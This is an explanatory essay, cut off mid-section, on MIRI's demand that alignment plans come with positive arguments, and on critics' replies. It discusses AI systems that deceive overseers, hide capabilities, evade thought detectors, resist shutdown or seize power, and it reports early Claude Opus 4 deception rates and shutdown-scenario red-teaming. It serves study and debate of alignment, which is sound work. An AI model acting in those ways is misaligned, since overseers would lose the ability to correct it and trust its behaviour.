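# MIRI's demand that alignment schemes come with positive arguments they will work

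## What does MIRI ask of a plan for making AI safe?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the alignment problem, which is how to build or train an artificial intelligence so that it does what its makers intend and does not harm people. MIRI's main concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to master most fields at or above human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the institute, and Nate Soares was its executive director in 2022. Both expect AGI to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like present methods. They published a book on the subject, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in 2025. Kraus (2025), reviewing it in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recounts that Yudkowsky announced on April 1, 2022, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity".

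MIRI asks anyone who proposes an alignment scheme (a way of building or training an AI so that it behaves as intended) to give a reason to expect the scheme to work, not just to note that nobody has found a flaw in it yet. A "positive argument" is such a reason, stated as a chain of factual assumptions from which it follows that the scheme will probably work. Yudkowsky's own phrases are "safety-story", from a pair of 2017 dialogues on computer security that begins with MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, and "justifiable cause to believe", from MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to be lethal. Later in 2022, Soares held a number of named research plans to the same standard.

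### Hiding a password and hashing it

The speakers in the first dialogue are Amber, a philanthropist who wants a more reliable internet, and Coral, a computer security professional who speaks for Yudkowsky. Their main example is a computer that checks passwords. The simplest design keeps a file of passwords and compares each login with it, so anyone who reads the file can log in as anyone else. A careful programmer imagines a thief trying to steal the file and moves it to a protected part of the disk. Amber suggests encrypting it. But the computer has to decrypt the file to check a login, so the key must also be stored on the machine, where the thief may get it too. Coral asks why they shouldn't encrypt the key as well, and go on until there are seven keys in seven hiding places.

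Amber finds this silly but cannot say why. Coral answers that the chance of getting the seventh key is not independent of the chance of getting the first two. Suppose an attacker has a one in ten chance of finding any given key. If the keys were independent, the chance of finding all seven would be one in ten million. But suppose the attacker also has a one in a hundred chance of finding a bug that reads the whole disk. That bug would expose all seven keys at once, so the chance of finding them all can never drop below one in a hundred, however many keys the programmer adds. Adding keys may even raise the chance, because each hiding place needs its own special code, and any of that code may contain the bug.

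Coral would have the computer store a one-way hash of the password instead of the password itself. The hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to run backwards. At login the computer hashes whatever the user typed and compares the two hashes. A thief who reads the file gets nothing that will work at the login prompt. Safety therefore no longer depends on nobody reading the disk, as it did with seven keys, when the machine could always rebuild the password and an attacker might trick it into doing so. Coral expects this defence to hold by itself, but would add two backups: protecting the file, in case somebody has secretly broken the hash function, and mixing a random string (a "salt") into each password before hashing, in case a user chose a weak one.

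Yudkowsky uses *ordinary paranoia* to describe a programmer who imagines particular attacks and blocks each one. *Security mindset*, a term he takes from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, adds the habit of looking for doubtful assumptions in one's own reasoning and designing the system so that it no longer needs them. A system's *safety-story* is the reasoning behind the belief that it is safe. A shorter story is usually better, though Coral, a character in Yudkowsky's dialogue, allows that two true assumptions are better than one false one.

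The dialogue also gives an example from AI. Yudkowsky had once proposed measuring how fast a growing AI system was improving, in case it made a breakthrough overnight with nobody watching. The person he was talking to thought that an AGI was unlikely to gain power so quickly. Yudkowsky replied that a designer should not have to guess. The system should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval, whether the improvement took a year or a millisecond. He admits that the suspension mechanism might fail, but the argument for safety no longer depends on how fast the system improves.

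### Writing the assumptions down

When Amber asks how anyone could learn to think this way, Coral offers an exercise and warns that it probably won't work. The exercise is to write down the safety-story, check that it includes all the factual assumptions, and then ask whether you believe them. The hard part is keeping the assumptions factual. "Nobody can guess the password" only states the outcome the designer wants. "The password is too hard to guess" and "the password has enough entropy" have the same defect, because "too hard" and "enough" still refer to what the designer wants.

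What MIRI's dialogue arrives at is a pair of neutral statements: every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, and no attacker makes more than a trillion guesses. The second then breaks down into three more:

- the system rejects attempts less than one second apart;
- the attacker gives up within a month;
- the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once.

One guess a second for 30 days over 300,000 connections comes to about 7.8 × 10¹¹ guesses, a little under a trillion. If passwords are uniformly random, 50 bits of entropy means 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, equally likely passwords, so a trillion guesses have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of finding a given one. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the password protects, but the designer can now argue about a specific number. This estimate depends on the passwords being uniformly random. If half of all users pick "password" and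 the other half pick at random with 100 bits of entropy, the whole distribution has 51 bits of entropy, but an attacker's first guess still succeeds half the time.

Yudkowsky stops there, but the example can be extended to an attacker who steals the file of hashes. This attacker can hash guesses on a private machine and compare them with the file, avoiding the login page's one-second delay. At a billion guesses a second, which ordinary graphics cards can exceed against a fast hash function, the attacker would pass a trillion guesses in 17 minutes and try every possible password in 13 days. The limit of a trillion guesses therefore held only while nobody read the file, an assumption the hash should have made unnecessary. Writing out the argument exposes this problem, which is hard to see in the bare claim that "nobody can guess the password", and also suggests how to fix it. With an 80-bit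 password, the same attacker would need about 38 million years, and a deliberately slow hash function would help too.

Yudkowsky wanted to do the same for AGI by replacing "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" with something a person could check. His attempt concerns a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent, a long series of small changes that each lower a measure of error called the loss function, L. Some settings of the weights would yield a system that works out how to kill its programmers. The safety-story then needs two claims. One is that gradient descent on L will only reach settings inside some subspace Q with properties P. The other is that a space with properties P contains none of the deadly settings.

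He adds that this still has too much goal-laden language, and he leaves Q and P blank. The form is still useful because it shows what an argument would have to establish. If Q is the entire space of weights, the first claim is trivially true but the second is false. Defining P as "harmless" makes the second claim trivially true, but then the first only restates the original hope. A real argument needs a P that somebody can check without already knowing whether the system is safe. Yudkowsky's article *AI safety mindset*, on the online reference site Arbital, links to a related rule for discussion. If a critic says that a plan will fail and the planner replies that it will be fine because of Y and Z, the planner should mark Y and Z as load-bearing parts of the plan.

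### Neither proof nor certainty

MIRI asks for less than mathematical proof. In point −2 of the preamble to MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out some decisive feat of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He is not asking for provable alignment, an AI that shares human values exactly, or absolute certainty that it won't kill everyone. Soares accepts the same threshold and calls the pursuit of provable safety guarantees "silly".

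Yudkowsky and Soares think the alignment problem can be solved. Yudkowsky guesses that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build an aligned superintelligence in six months, and Soares compares the task to mastering an ordinary scientific field. They worry about having to solve it soon, with no second try after a fatal mistake.

The bar is very low in one respect, because no other industry would tolerate a risk of that size. But an estimate of 40% needs justification as much as an estimate of 1% does, and MIRI thinks that justification is missing.

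A proof would not be enough either. The Arbital article describes a builder who proves mathematically that his program can answer a password attempt only with "Yep" or "Nope", and then puts the machine in a fortress behind 12 keys. A cryptographer explains that the password can still be extracted, because the program compares the attempt with the true password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch. An attempt that begins correctly therefore gets a very slightly slower "Nope", which lets an attacker find the 20 characters one after another. With 95 characters on a keyboard, that takes at most 1,900 candidates instead of 95²⁰, though each must be tried many times to average out the noise. The builder's proof was valid, but it did not cover how long the program takes to answer.

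### The comparison with ciphers

Cryptographers seem to break Yudkowsky's rule. The ciphers in wide use have no complete proof of security, and people trust them largely because experts have tried for years to break them and failed, which looks a lot like trusting a lack of known failures. Schneier writes in *Schneier's Law* that the only way to prove an algorithm strong is "years of analysis by the best cryptographers around". RSA is an encryption system that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and Schneier (1999) wrote in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* that no one could duplicate the confidence it offered after 20 years of review. According to Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, standard ciphers and hash functions have withstood thousands of hours of expert attack, most of it unpublished because it failed.

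Aumasson also bases some of the trust on design, arguing that the overall constructions are secure and that designers strip the core of any mathematical pattern an attacker could use. Yudkowsky similarly says of RSA that nobody has proved factoring is hard, but there are mathematical arguments that it probably is. Even without such arguments, a long record of failed attacks would surely be some evidence of security, and Yudkowsky does not deny this. In the Arbital article he calls such a record "just a probabilistic argument" and tells designers to presume every idea flawed until it has survived a sustained attack.

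How much a failure to find flaws counts in a scheme's favor depends on how good the search was. If nine schemes in ten have a fatal flaw and the search catches 95% of those flaws, a scheme that passes the search still has about a 31% chance of being fatally flawed. If the search catches only 20% of them, the chance is about 88%. A failure to find flaws can therefore be one step in a positive argument, provided that another step gives a reason to think the search would have found them.

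Ciphers supply that other step unusually well. Researchers test the narrow, explicit assumption that nobody can recover the key in fewer than a certain number of operations. Attackers can see the whole algorithm, and a successful attack is hard to dispute. An attack in a research paper also hurts nobody, so the field can invite its best people to try for decades and to start again after each break. Under weaker conditions, a cipher's survival soon stops being a good reason to trust it. Schneier had a client with no training who insisted on designing his own cipher. Schneier's company broke it in a day, broke the repaired version in two days, and broke the next one as well. The fourth survived the 40 hours that the contract allowed, and the client was satisfied. Schneier thought the client was in a way worse off than at the start, because the flaws were no longer obvious.

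A case from July 2026 bears on both sides. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how researchers at the AI company used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find new attacks on two algorithms. One was HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, which was fairly far along in evaluation for a future standard. Earlier reviewers had missed the attack, although Green (2026) points out in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* that it needed no new mathematics, only well-known tools that nobody had put together in this way. Green puts the damage at roughly half the bits of security. According to Aumasson, one version drops from a target of 128 bits to at most 108, and speculatively to as few as 81, which cuts the attacker's work by a factor of between a million and 140 trillion.

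However, no production system depended on HAWK. Its designers had published a weakened version as a challenge, and the new method broke that version in a few hours. The second target was AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. The model improved an attack on a version with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of the full 10, but found nothing stronger. Aumasson thinks this failure may be the more significant result. He has a point, since a capable new model searched for weaknesses in a well-studied cipher and found none that threaten the full version.

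So MIRI would be wrong to ignore failed attacks. But the cipher case does little to support an alignment scheme whose assumptions nobody has written down, or one whose decisive test could kill the people running it.

A commenter on the Arbital article raised a further doubt about how far the analogy with security extends. The commenter thought it reasonable to assume that a system built to maximise something may do so in ways its builders did not foresee, but much more speculative to assume that any impressive use of gradient descent may produce a malicious superintelligence, and found no defence of the second assumption in the article. Another participant replied that evolution, also a kind of hill-climbing, produced human beings, whose aims differ from the criterion that selected them.

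### Who bears the burden of proof?

Critics say that if everyone with a plan must make a positive case for it, then MIRI must also make one for its own conclusion that all the current plans fail.

MIRI claims both that nobody has shown that any current plan will work and that the current plans will fail. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky asks for reason to believe that an AGI will leave survivors, and he also states flatly that present techniques are not on course to produce one that does. The 2025 book makes the second claim about superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*.

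Soares gives reasons for the stronger claim. He expects an AI's abilities to carry over into domains far from its training, because many different training tasks teach it the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully. He sees nothing comparable that would pull its goals towards what its makers want. His precedent is human evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who invented condoms. These reasons have to be judged on their own, because the lack of a positive argument for a plan doesn't support the stronger claim. A plan can succeed even if nobody knew beforehand why it would.

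The critics mostly aim at this stronger claim. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* should be full of evidence that building superintelligence would kill everyone, but isn't. They run an AI company, so they have a stake in the answer, but their complaint could still be right. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* makes a more limited criticism. It accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's case for putting the probability above 98%. A reader could accept either complaint and still think that no existing plan gives adequate reason to expect success.

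The weaker claim, that a plan lacks a positive argument, also needs support. A critic has to read the plan and point to the missing step, and the planner may then be able to supply it. Even a correct criticism does not show how likely the plan is to fail. Yudkowsky presumes failure partly because most new ciphers turn out to be breakable and partly because earlier alignment proposals have not been complete solutions. He says bridges are different, since most good-faith designs by competent engineers produce a pretty good bridge. Whether AI systems are more like ciphers or bridges is a factual question that the demand for positive arguments does not settle.

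Soares thinks the chance of catastrophe is very large, and he does not want to rest the case for waiting on the argument that even a tiny risk to everyone's life is reason enough. He therefore needs a further argument that failure is likely to get from "no one has shown that this works" to alarm, though that argument need not put the chance of failure anywhere near 98%.

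## Why does MIRI say that finding no failures shows so little?

Garriga-Alonso (2025) writes in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* that, by late 2025, nobody had observed an AI scheming to take over the world. He asks why AIs would suddenly start having such thoughts if they never have before. MIRI thinks a record like this shows very little. In 2022, Soares expected AIs to keep improving on measures of alignment and the results to build "a false sense of security".

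As with ciphers, the worth of a clean record depends on how often an unsafe system would produce one too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

odds of safety after testing = odds before testing × P(clean record if safe) / P(clean record if unsafe).

Suppose a safe system always passes its tests, and that before testing a system seems equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If an unsafe system also always passes, the chance of safety after a pass stays at 50%. If an unsafe system passes nine times in ten, the chance rises to 53%, and if it passes only one time in ten, to 91%. So a clean record is worthless only if unsafe systems pass as often as safe ones, but it is weak evidence whenever unsafe systems usually pass. That weakness is enough for MIRI to reject a clean record as the whole case for a plan. Soares mostly makes this weaker claim,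 as when he calls a language model's skill at moral questions "not much evidence either way".

Passing a test can even be evidence that a system is unsafe. A well-meaning but clumsy AI may make mistakes, while an unsafe one that is trying to pass will be careful not to. If a safe system passes 80% of the time and an unsafe one always passes, a pass lowers the chance that the system is safe from 50% to 44%.

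Running more tests helps if they are independent. If two independent tests each catch nine in ten unsafe systems, passing both raises the chance that a system is safe from 50% to 99%. But if an unsafe system passes the second test for the same reason it passed the first, the second test adds no evidence of safety, just as hiding a seventh key on a disk adds no protection against a bug that reads the whole disk.

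Tests without a failure limit the likely failure rate only in situations like those tested, and most of MIRI's argument concerns situations that are not like them. After 10,000 independent trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate in similar situations is below about 0.03%. That would be acceptable for many products, though at a million uses a day it still allows about 300 failures daily.

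### Rare failures and the search for them

In Yudkowsky's first dialogue, Coral imagines a program that takes one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, a random input has a 10⁻²³⁰⁰ chance of being bad. A computer that had tried a billion random inputs every second since the Big Bang would almost certainly have found no failures, since its chance of hitting a bad input would be about 4 in 10²²⁷⁴. But someone who understands the program may find a bad input quickly, because they don't have to guess at random.

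Amber takes this to mean that the programmer faces an opponent who may be smarter. Coral says this is almost right, but that the problem is optimization, whether or not it comes from an adversary. A process that systematically selects for particular outcomes pushes the program into states that would rarely arise by accident. A thief can apply this pressure, but so can training, which searches for network weights that score well, and an AI's own planning, which searches for actions that reach a goal. Yudkowsky concludes in MIRI's dialogue that nobody should build an AI that runs a search that would hurt people if it found anything, and rely on it finding nothing.

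The dialogue describes a real case in which companies sent automated mail from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not control, and assumed that nobody would receive the replies. Then someone registered the domain and received them, including some that contained bank account statements.

In the second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber has invested in a company whose drones will buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. She expects its head, Mr. Topaz, to say that testing whether the drones crash or give out too much money is enough. Coral agrees that ordinary testing fixes ordinary bugs, which turn up often enough to bother a fair share of users. But testing misses holes that people find only by looking for them, and a drone that carries money gives people a reason to look. Coral also accepts that fixing bugs as they show up is sensible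 for a product that handles no money, holds no valuable data and cannot hurt anyone.

One reader of the dialogue asked why the company shouldn't put a copy of the system in a sandbox and pay people to break it. Paid attackers would search for failures, which random tests don't do. AI developers now automate something similar. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) describes how Anthropic, where he works on alignment, gives one model a scenario to investigate, such as an imminent shutdown. That model tries to get another model to misbehave, and a third judges the result. He calls the method very imperfect but the best measure of alignment available. The kilobyte example is therefore a reason to test by searching, and a good enough search could lower the chance that an unsafe system passes. But testers can only search for failures in a system that already exists, under conditions they can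 safely create.

### From harmless tests to dangerous use

Yudkowsky's larger worry is that developers must test an AI under one set of conditions and rely on it under another. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he calls the first time an AI operates at a dangerous level of ability the "first critical try", because a failure of alignment at that point kills everyone and nobody gets to try again. Developers also can't train an AI by letting it commit lethal acts, marking them as wrong and adjusting the weights. It has to learn good behaviour in settings where bad behaviour is harmless, and that good behaviour has to carry over to dangerous ones.

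Yudkowsky and Soares put the point more simply in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online material for their 2025 book. They imagine that you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob dictator of your country, and you first try him out as mock dictator of your town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and could still beat him up, and he has no army to send against parliament. A patient would-be tyrant would behave just as well under those conditions, so Bob's good behavior is little evidence that he is honest.

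Developers could instead try to trick an AI into believing that it could seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this trains an AI too dim to see through the trick. They add that an AI that has built its own escape route understands it in detail, unlike one that has only been told a route exists. They allow that a well-developed theory of cognition could predict behavior in the real situation from behavior in the staged one, but nobody would have tested that theory on an AI that really could seize power.

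*AGI Ruin* also argues that some problems may go unseen because they do not arise at all in weaker systems. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that behaves well to deceive its programmers. If this problem is typical in how early it appears, he reasons, then about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will appear later. He makes clear that this is a guess made in ignorance. Anyone who thinks deception appears unusually late could estimate a smaller share.

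Another difficulty is that training responds only to what a system does. Two systems may give the same answers, one because it means well and the other because it has worked out what its examiners want, and training on the answers cannot distinguish between them. An AI that understands its situation can also hide how capable it is.

Reading the AI's thoughts directly would help, but Yudkowsky warns against training the AI to satisfy the tool that reads them. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 candidate systems are planning harm, and that a detector catches 90 of them. Rejecting those leaves 910 systems, 10 of them bad, so the share of bad systems falls from 10% to about 1%. But the detector cannot find the last ten, and further training against it will favour thoughts it cannot read. Yudkowsky acknowledges both the improvement and this side effect, but he doesn't estimate their sizes, and the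 value of the method depends on them.

None of this shows that an AI's behaviour will change. Every test differs from real use in some way, and many results still hold. Doctors in Peru can rely on a drug trial in Norway because they know a good deal about which differences between patients matter. MIRI has good grounds for saying that AI researchers have no comparable knowledge of how a system changes when it gains options it never had before, which makes a record of no failures hard to interpret. To expect failure, one needs a reason to think that alignment in particular will not carry over from tests to real use.

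### OpenMind's clean record

Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI begins to work very well in fields far outside its training but its alignment does not carry over to them. In his illustration, a fictional team called OpenMind trains AIs in video games and simulations to pursue goals that the operators describe in English. It also trains them to let certain characters remove them from a game, to refrain from strip-mining in *Minecraft*, and to answer moral dilemmas correctly. Everything works, and the team decides that alignment was easy. Then one system makes the turn. The lessons it learned about thinking clearly carry over to its new situation, but its willingness to accept shutdown does not, and it starts deceiving people when that is useful.

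OpenMind is a made-up example, and Barnett and colleagues criticize the 2025 book for relying on such parables. The prediction therefore depends on Soares's reasons for thinking that abilities carry over beyond training and goals do not. He says that different kinds of training teach lessons about thinking that share a simple logical structure. Yudkowsky adds that training corrects wrong beliefs because they produce wrong predictions, but nothing similar corrects a goal that agrees with the developers' goal in every training situation and departs from it elsewhere. Soares calls the goal a "free parameter" because the same skills serve almost any goal. Greater skill may even undo some of the training, because a capable system can work out that being shut down would stop it from achieving nearly anything.

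Yudkowsky uses the same precedent as Soares, human evolution, and stresses the timing. Humans departed from evolution's criterion, reproductive success, late and suddenly, with modern technology such as contraception. They had not yet done so when they took up farming, some 40,000 years into what he treats as a 50,000-year rise. An observer who checked once every thousand years would have found no departure nearly fifty times in a row.

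If Soares is right, an unsafe AI passes almost every test given before the turn, so a clean record is almost no evidence of safety. How much the record tells a reader therefore depends on how likely they think his account is. A reader who gives it a 60% chance of being right, and otherwise expects an unsafe system to pass one time in ten, would put the overall probability of an unsafe system passing at 0.64. For that reader, a clean record raises the chance of safety from 50% to 61%. If they gave the account a 20% chance instead, the same record would raise the chance of safety to 78%.

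### Does training have an enemy?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, criticised the comparison with security in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). He argues that a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. Gradient descent does not adapt to get around a training technique, so he considers a technique that gives an AI acceptable values 99% of the time close to a full solution.

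A technique like that would easily meet Yudkowsky's own standard, which allows nearly a 50% chance of disaster. But developers would have difficulty knowing they had one, because they could measure the 99% only on systems too weak to be dangerous. They would then have to assume that it holds for stronger systems, which MIRI doubts.

MIRI's argument doesn't depend on there being an adversary either. Using a detector as a training target favours thoughts hidden from the detector, even if nobody intends this. But Pope is right that a search for low error is not in itself a search for harm. The kilobyte example is frightening only because somebody is looking for the bad inputs. It assumes that training or planning selects for their equivalent in an AI, but whether that happens is a factual question.

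Pope accepts that users attack deployed models and that a misaligned AI would be an adversary. He thinks the aim should be to avoid creating a hostile AI, and notes that Yudkowsky agrees but considers this much harder. He also doubts that a good AI must have no inputs that would make it act badly. Torture or starvation could make any decent person act badly, and decent people try to avoid such situations. An AI that steers away from whatever would corrupt it might be safe even if a googol of such inputs exist. This is a fair answer to the kilobyte example if the AI recognises the danger and wants to avoid it.

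### Was evolution one training run or many?

Pope's other main objection is to the human precedent. Evolution shapes the genome, which sets up how a brain learns, much as training code sets up how a network learns. A person's values develop afterwards, through experience, and each generation starts afresh. People who like ice cream grew up in a world where eating it was rewarding. They did not first learn to want gazelle on the savannah and then switch to ice cream. Pope therefore compares ancestral and modern humans to two training runs on different data, whereas the worry about AI concerns one trained system that meets new conditions. Two separate runs usually differ more than one system does across conditions, so the comparison makes AI look less predictable than it is.

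Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also attributes humanity's sudden rise to causes specific to evolution. Animals learn a lot in their lifetimes, but almost all of it is lost when they die. Once humans could pass on what they had learned, they quickly advanced far beyond other species. AI training has no comparable loss to eliminate, so Pope expects no similar leap. *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* counters that a case can still be cited as precedent after it has been fully explained, since otherwise most arguments from precedent would be ruled out.

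Soares replied to a later essay by Pope and Nora Belrose in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), though he admitted he had only skimmed it. He compared present AIs to squirrels, which reproduce well and have not invented birth control. He said this is "no substantial evidence" about what squirrels would do if they became much cleverer. The comparison explains why a clean record fits his theory, but it doesn't support the theory, which still needs evolution to be a good guide. Pope answered that Soares had misread the essay, which argued that human values are easy for a network to learn and act on, so an AI would become aligned before it became able to destroy civilisation. Whether or not it is right, this is a positive argument in MIRI's sense, because it makes a claim about the order of events that people can examine.

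In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares accept many of the differences and argue that they support their case. Natural selection had to fit everything into about 750 megabytes of DNA, and making a person who really is a good friend took fewer instructions than listing every occasion on which to look like one. Gradient descent adjusts billions of weights, so it has room for such a list. A model can also predict what friendly people say without becoming friendly, just as it can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

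This answers the hope that AIs will turn out like people, but it also weakens evolution as a precedent. *AGI Ruin* treats evolution as the only known case of an outer search producing general intelligence. The more AI training differs from evolution, the less we can learn about AI from that one case, in either direction. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* also disputes what happened in that case. It argues that people do care about something like reproductive fitness, and adds that models already follow instructions on tasks well beyond those where they learned to follow them.

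*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes a different precedent, which Paul Christiano had suggested in 2022. Breeders choose what to select for and can change course when they dislike the result. Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, guessed that humans bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human ability, and that careful breeding might keep working far beyond it. But breeding can also have unintended effects, as when people selected pugs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe.

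### How much can weaker systems teach?

Christiano raised the breeding comparison in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer*, his reply to *AGI Ruin*. He agreed with much of Yudkowsky's account of the danger, including the need to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he accused Yudkowsky of wrongly inferring from this that researchers can learn nothing from experiments and failures beforehand. He expected them to learn a lot by building small examples of alignment failures and trying out remedies. *AGI Ruin* does say that developers can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, so the disagreement is over how well that information applies to stronger ones.

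How much a record of passed tests shows depends a lot on how big the next step is. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Newtonian mechanics passed a huge number of tests and still fails near the speed of light, with only small anomalies, such as an oddity in Mercury's orbit, as a warning. But it fails gradually. A moving clock runs slow by 0.005% at 1% of the speed of light, by 0.5% at 10%, and by 56% at 90%. Engineers would see the error growing if they could raise the speed in stages and measure at each one, but not if they had to go straight to 90%.

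Garriga-Alonso thinks AI developers are in the first position. In a passage quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he argues that they can fail many times and learn from it, because progress has been smooth, models improve fairly slowly during training, and the capital a new model requires will keep it from gaining a decisive advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that progress has been smooth and still object that an AI's options may change abruptly, since at some point it becomes able to overpower people. Garriga-Alonso's answer to them depends on his claim that no single model will gain a decisive advantage, which smooth test scores do not establish.

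Weaker systems have, in fact, shown failures. Leike reports that early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 showed record rates of deception, most of which the company reduced before release. In 2025 he feared that expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, would make such problems unmanageable, but he now says his internal memo about it "didn't age well". This record is better evidence than an absence of failures, because researchers found a problem, treated it, and could check the treatment on later models. *AGI Ruin* warns that a problem may return in more capable models after it is first patched, and no model so far has tested that warning at the level Yudkowsky has in mind. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak finds that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but that alignment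 has not improved enough to match the higher stakes.

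## Which alignment plans did Soares test, and what did their authors answer?

Soon after describing the sharp left turn, Soares reviewed the field's research plans in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He asked whether each plan, if it succeeded on its own terms, would keep an AI directed at what its makers chose once its abilities had spread far beyond its training.

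This test is easier to pass than the demand for a positive argument, because it doesn't depend on how likely the plan is to succeed. Soares was judging how researchers spend their time, not whether anyone should switch on a machine, and he would have welcomed a hundred long shots. If 100 independent lines of research each had a 2% chance of solving the problem, the chance that at least one would solve it would be about 87%. With four lines, it would be about 8%. As with the seven keys, this calculation holds only if the lines would fail for different reasons.

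Most of the post consists of dialogues with imaginary versions of real researchers, and Soares warns that he has probably misunderstood their proposals in important ways. He showed a few of the dialogues to the researchers they portray, then stopped because it was taking too long. The researchers' later written responses therefore matter as much as his verdicts.

### Truthful AI

Owen Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors had proposed training AIs to be truthful. In Soares's version of the idea, developers could then ask an AI whether it was plotting against them and how to fix it, early enough for the answer to be useful.

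When a plan starts from a reliably truthful AI, Soares asks how the AI would become truthful and what would keep it that way. He compares this with the simpler task of building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. That AI would not have to accept being shut down, and diamond is just carbon atoms bonded in a certain lattice. Truthfulness is harder to define, because it depends on what the operators believe and on which ways of translating the AI's foreign concepts count as manipulation. Yet Soares thinks nobody knows how to build even the diamond-maker, let alone a reliably truthful AI. Training could produce a system that makes diamond-like things in many test environments and then pursues something else.

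One commenter tried to write the missing plan for the diamond-maker. The AI would train in simulated worlds with different physics, so that it kept its concept of diamond as its picture of matter changed, and in worlds where it could tamper with its own sensors but lost reward for doing so. Another commenter answered that every step of the form "train it on X so that it learns Y" assumed the alignment it was meant to produce, and that a deceptive AI could pass all the exercises and wait. A different reader doubted the comparison with diamonds, since a method for teaching an AI good values might depend on features of those values that diamonds lack.

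Cotton-Barratt replied on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* that truthfulness was never meant to solve the hard part. He said it might leave society better placed to handle alignment later, and might draw in talented people who would otherwise not work on anything related. He also said he could not see the hard part clearly, and feared that attacking it directly too early would miss the point. He preferred to work on things he could make progress on and check back from time to time.

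Cotton-Barratt and Soares agree on what truthfulness research lacks but disagree on whether that is a reason to stop doing it. Cotton-Barratt's position is reasonable for a researcher choosing a project, but it would not be enough for a company that proposed to rely on an AI's honesty.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a line of research at Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC). As developers train an AI, they also train a second system, a "reporter", to state what the AI knows. In the dialogue, Soares has another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, speak for ELK, because Christiano had been on vacation when Soares last tried to understand it. In Soares's telling, the reporter warns when the AI starts to contemplate deception, a third system uses the warning to bring out the bad behaviour, and gradient descent trains it away.

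Soares doubts that gradient descent will still have that much control, because an AI might gain abilities by thinking and learning on its own, much as people did through culture. He also expects the reporter to lose track of what the AI is thinking. He compares this to scanning mammal brains throughout their evolution with tools that can decode the visual cortex. The tools keep working up to the primates, but when one species invents language and topology, they cannot interpret its thoughts. A reporter that did keep up would have to understand an alien mind, which probably requires dangerous abilities. Somebody would then have to keep the reporter honest through its own sharp left turn, which is the problem Truthful AI began with.

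Christiano replied that he had often considered abilities that arise outside gradient descent, such as when an AI searches for plans internally, chooses its own ways of thinking, or designs new algorithms. He thought some of these posed real problems, but none looked fatal. He argued that an AI aligned up to that point would want its new ways of thinking to stay aligned, and would work on the problem as future humans would. ARC's daily work was to write down particular ways an AI's abilities might extend beyond training, such as longer chains of valid deduction, and to check whether a proposed safety method would extend with them. He asked Soares to do the same by describing what computation the AI is running when the reporter fails, and why the reporter fails there.

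The researcher John Wentworth objected that stating a problem concretely may be the hardest part of solving it. He argued that someone who works only on difficulties they can already describe will neglect the ones they can't, and he called this the opposite of security mindset. Christiano answered with an analogy in which a cryptographer fixes a known hole that lets an eavesdropper intercept messages, while a sceptic complains that the real difficulty is that security is hard. He said that people with a security mindset spend most of their time on concrete risks. Wentworth said he basically accepted this.

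Christiano has the stronger position in this exchange by the standard of Yudkowsky's own dialogue. The prediction that "the reporter's abilities will fall off a cliff" has no stated mechanism, and neither does the hope that "nobody can guess the password". But Christiano's request for detail does not give ELK the argument it lacks. ARC was still looking for an algorithm that worked, and Christiano conceded that Soares could fairly call ARC's own hopes too vague to engage with.

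A commenter who worked on ELK added that it was not designed for the sharp left turn. The commenter argued that training a powerful AI on the tasks developers now know how to use would lead to disaster even if its abilities grew smoothly, and that ELK was part of a solution to that problem. Another participant disagreed, because a reporter trained on questions people can answer still has to answer correctly the questions they can't.

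### Natural abstractions and interpretability

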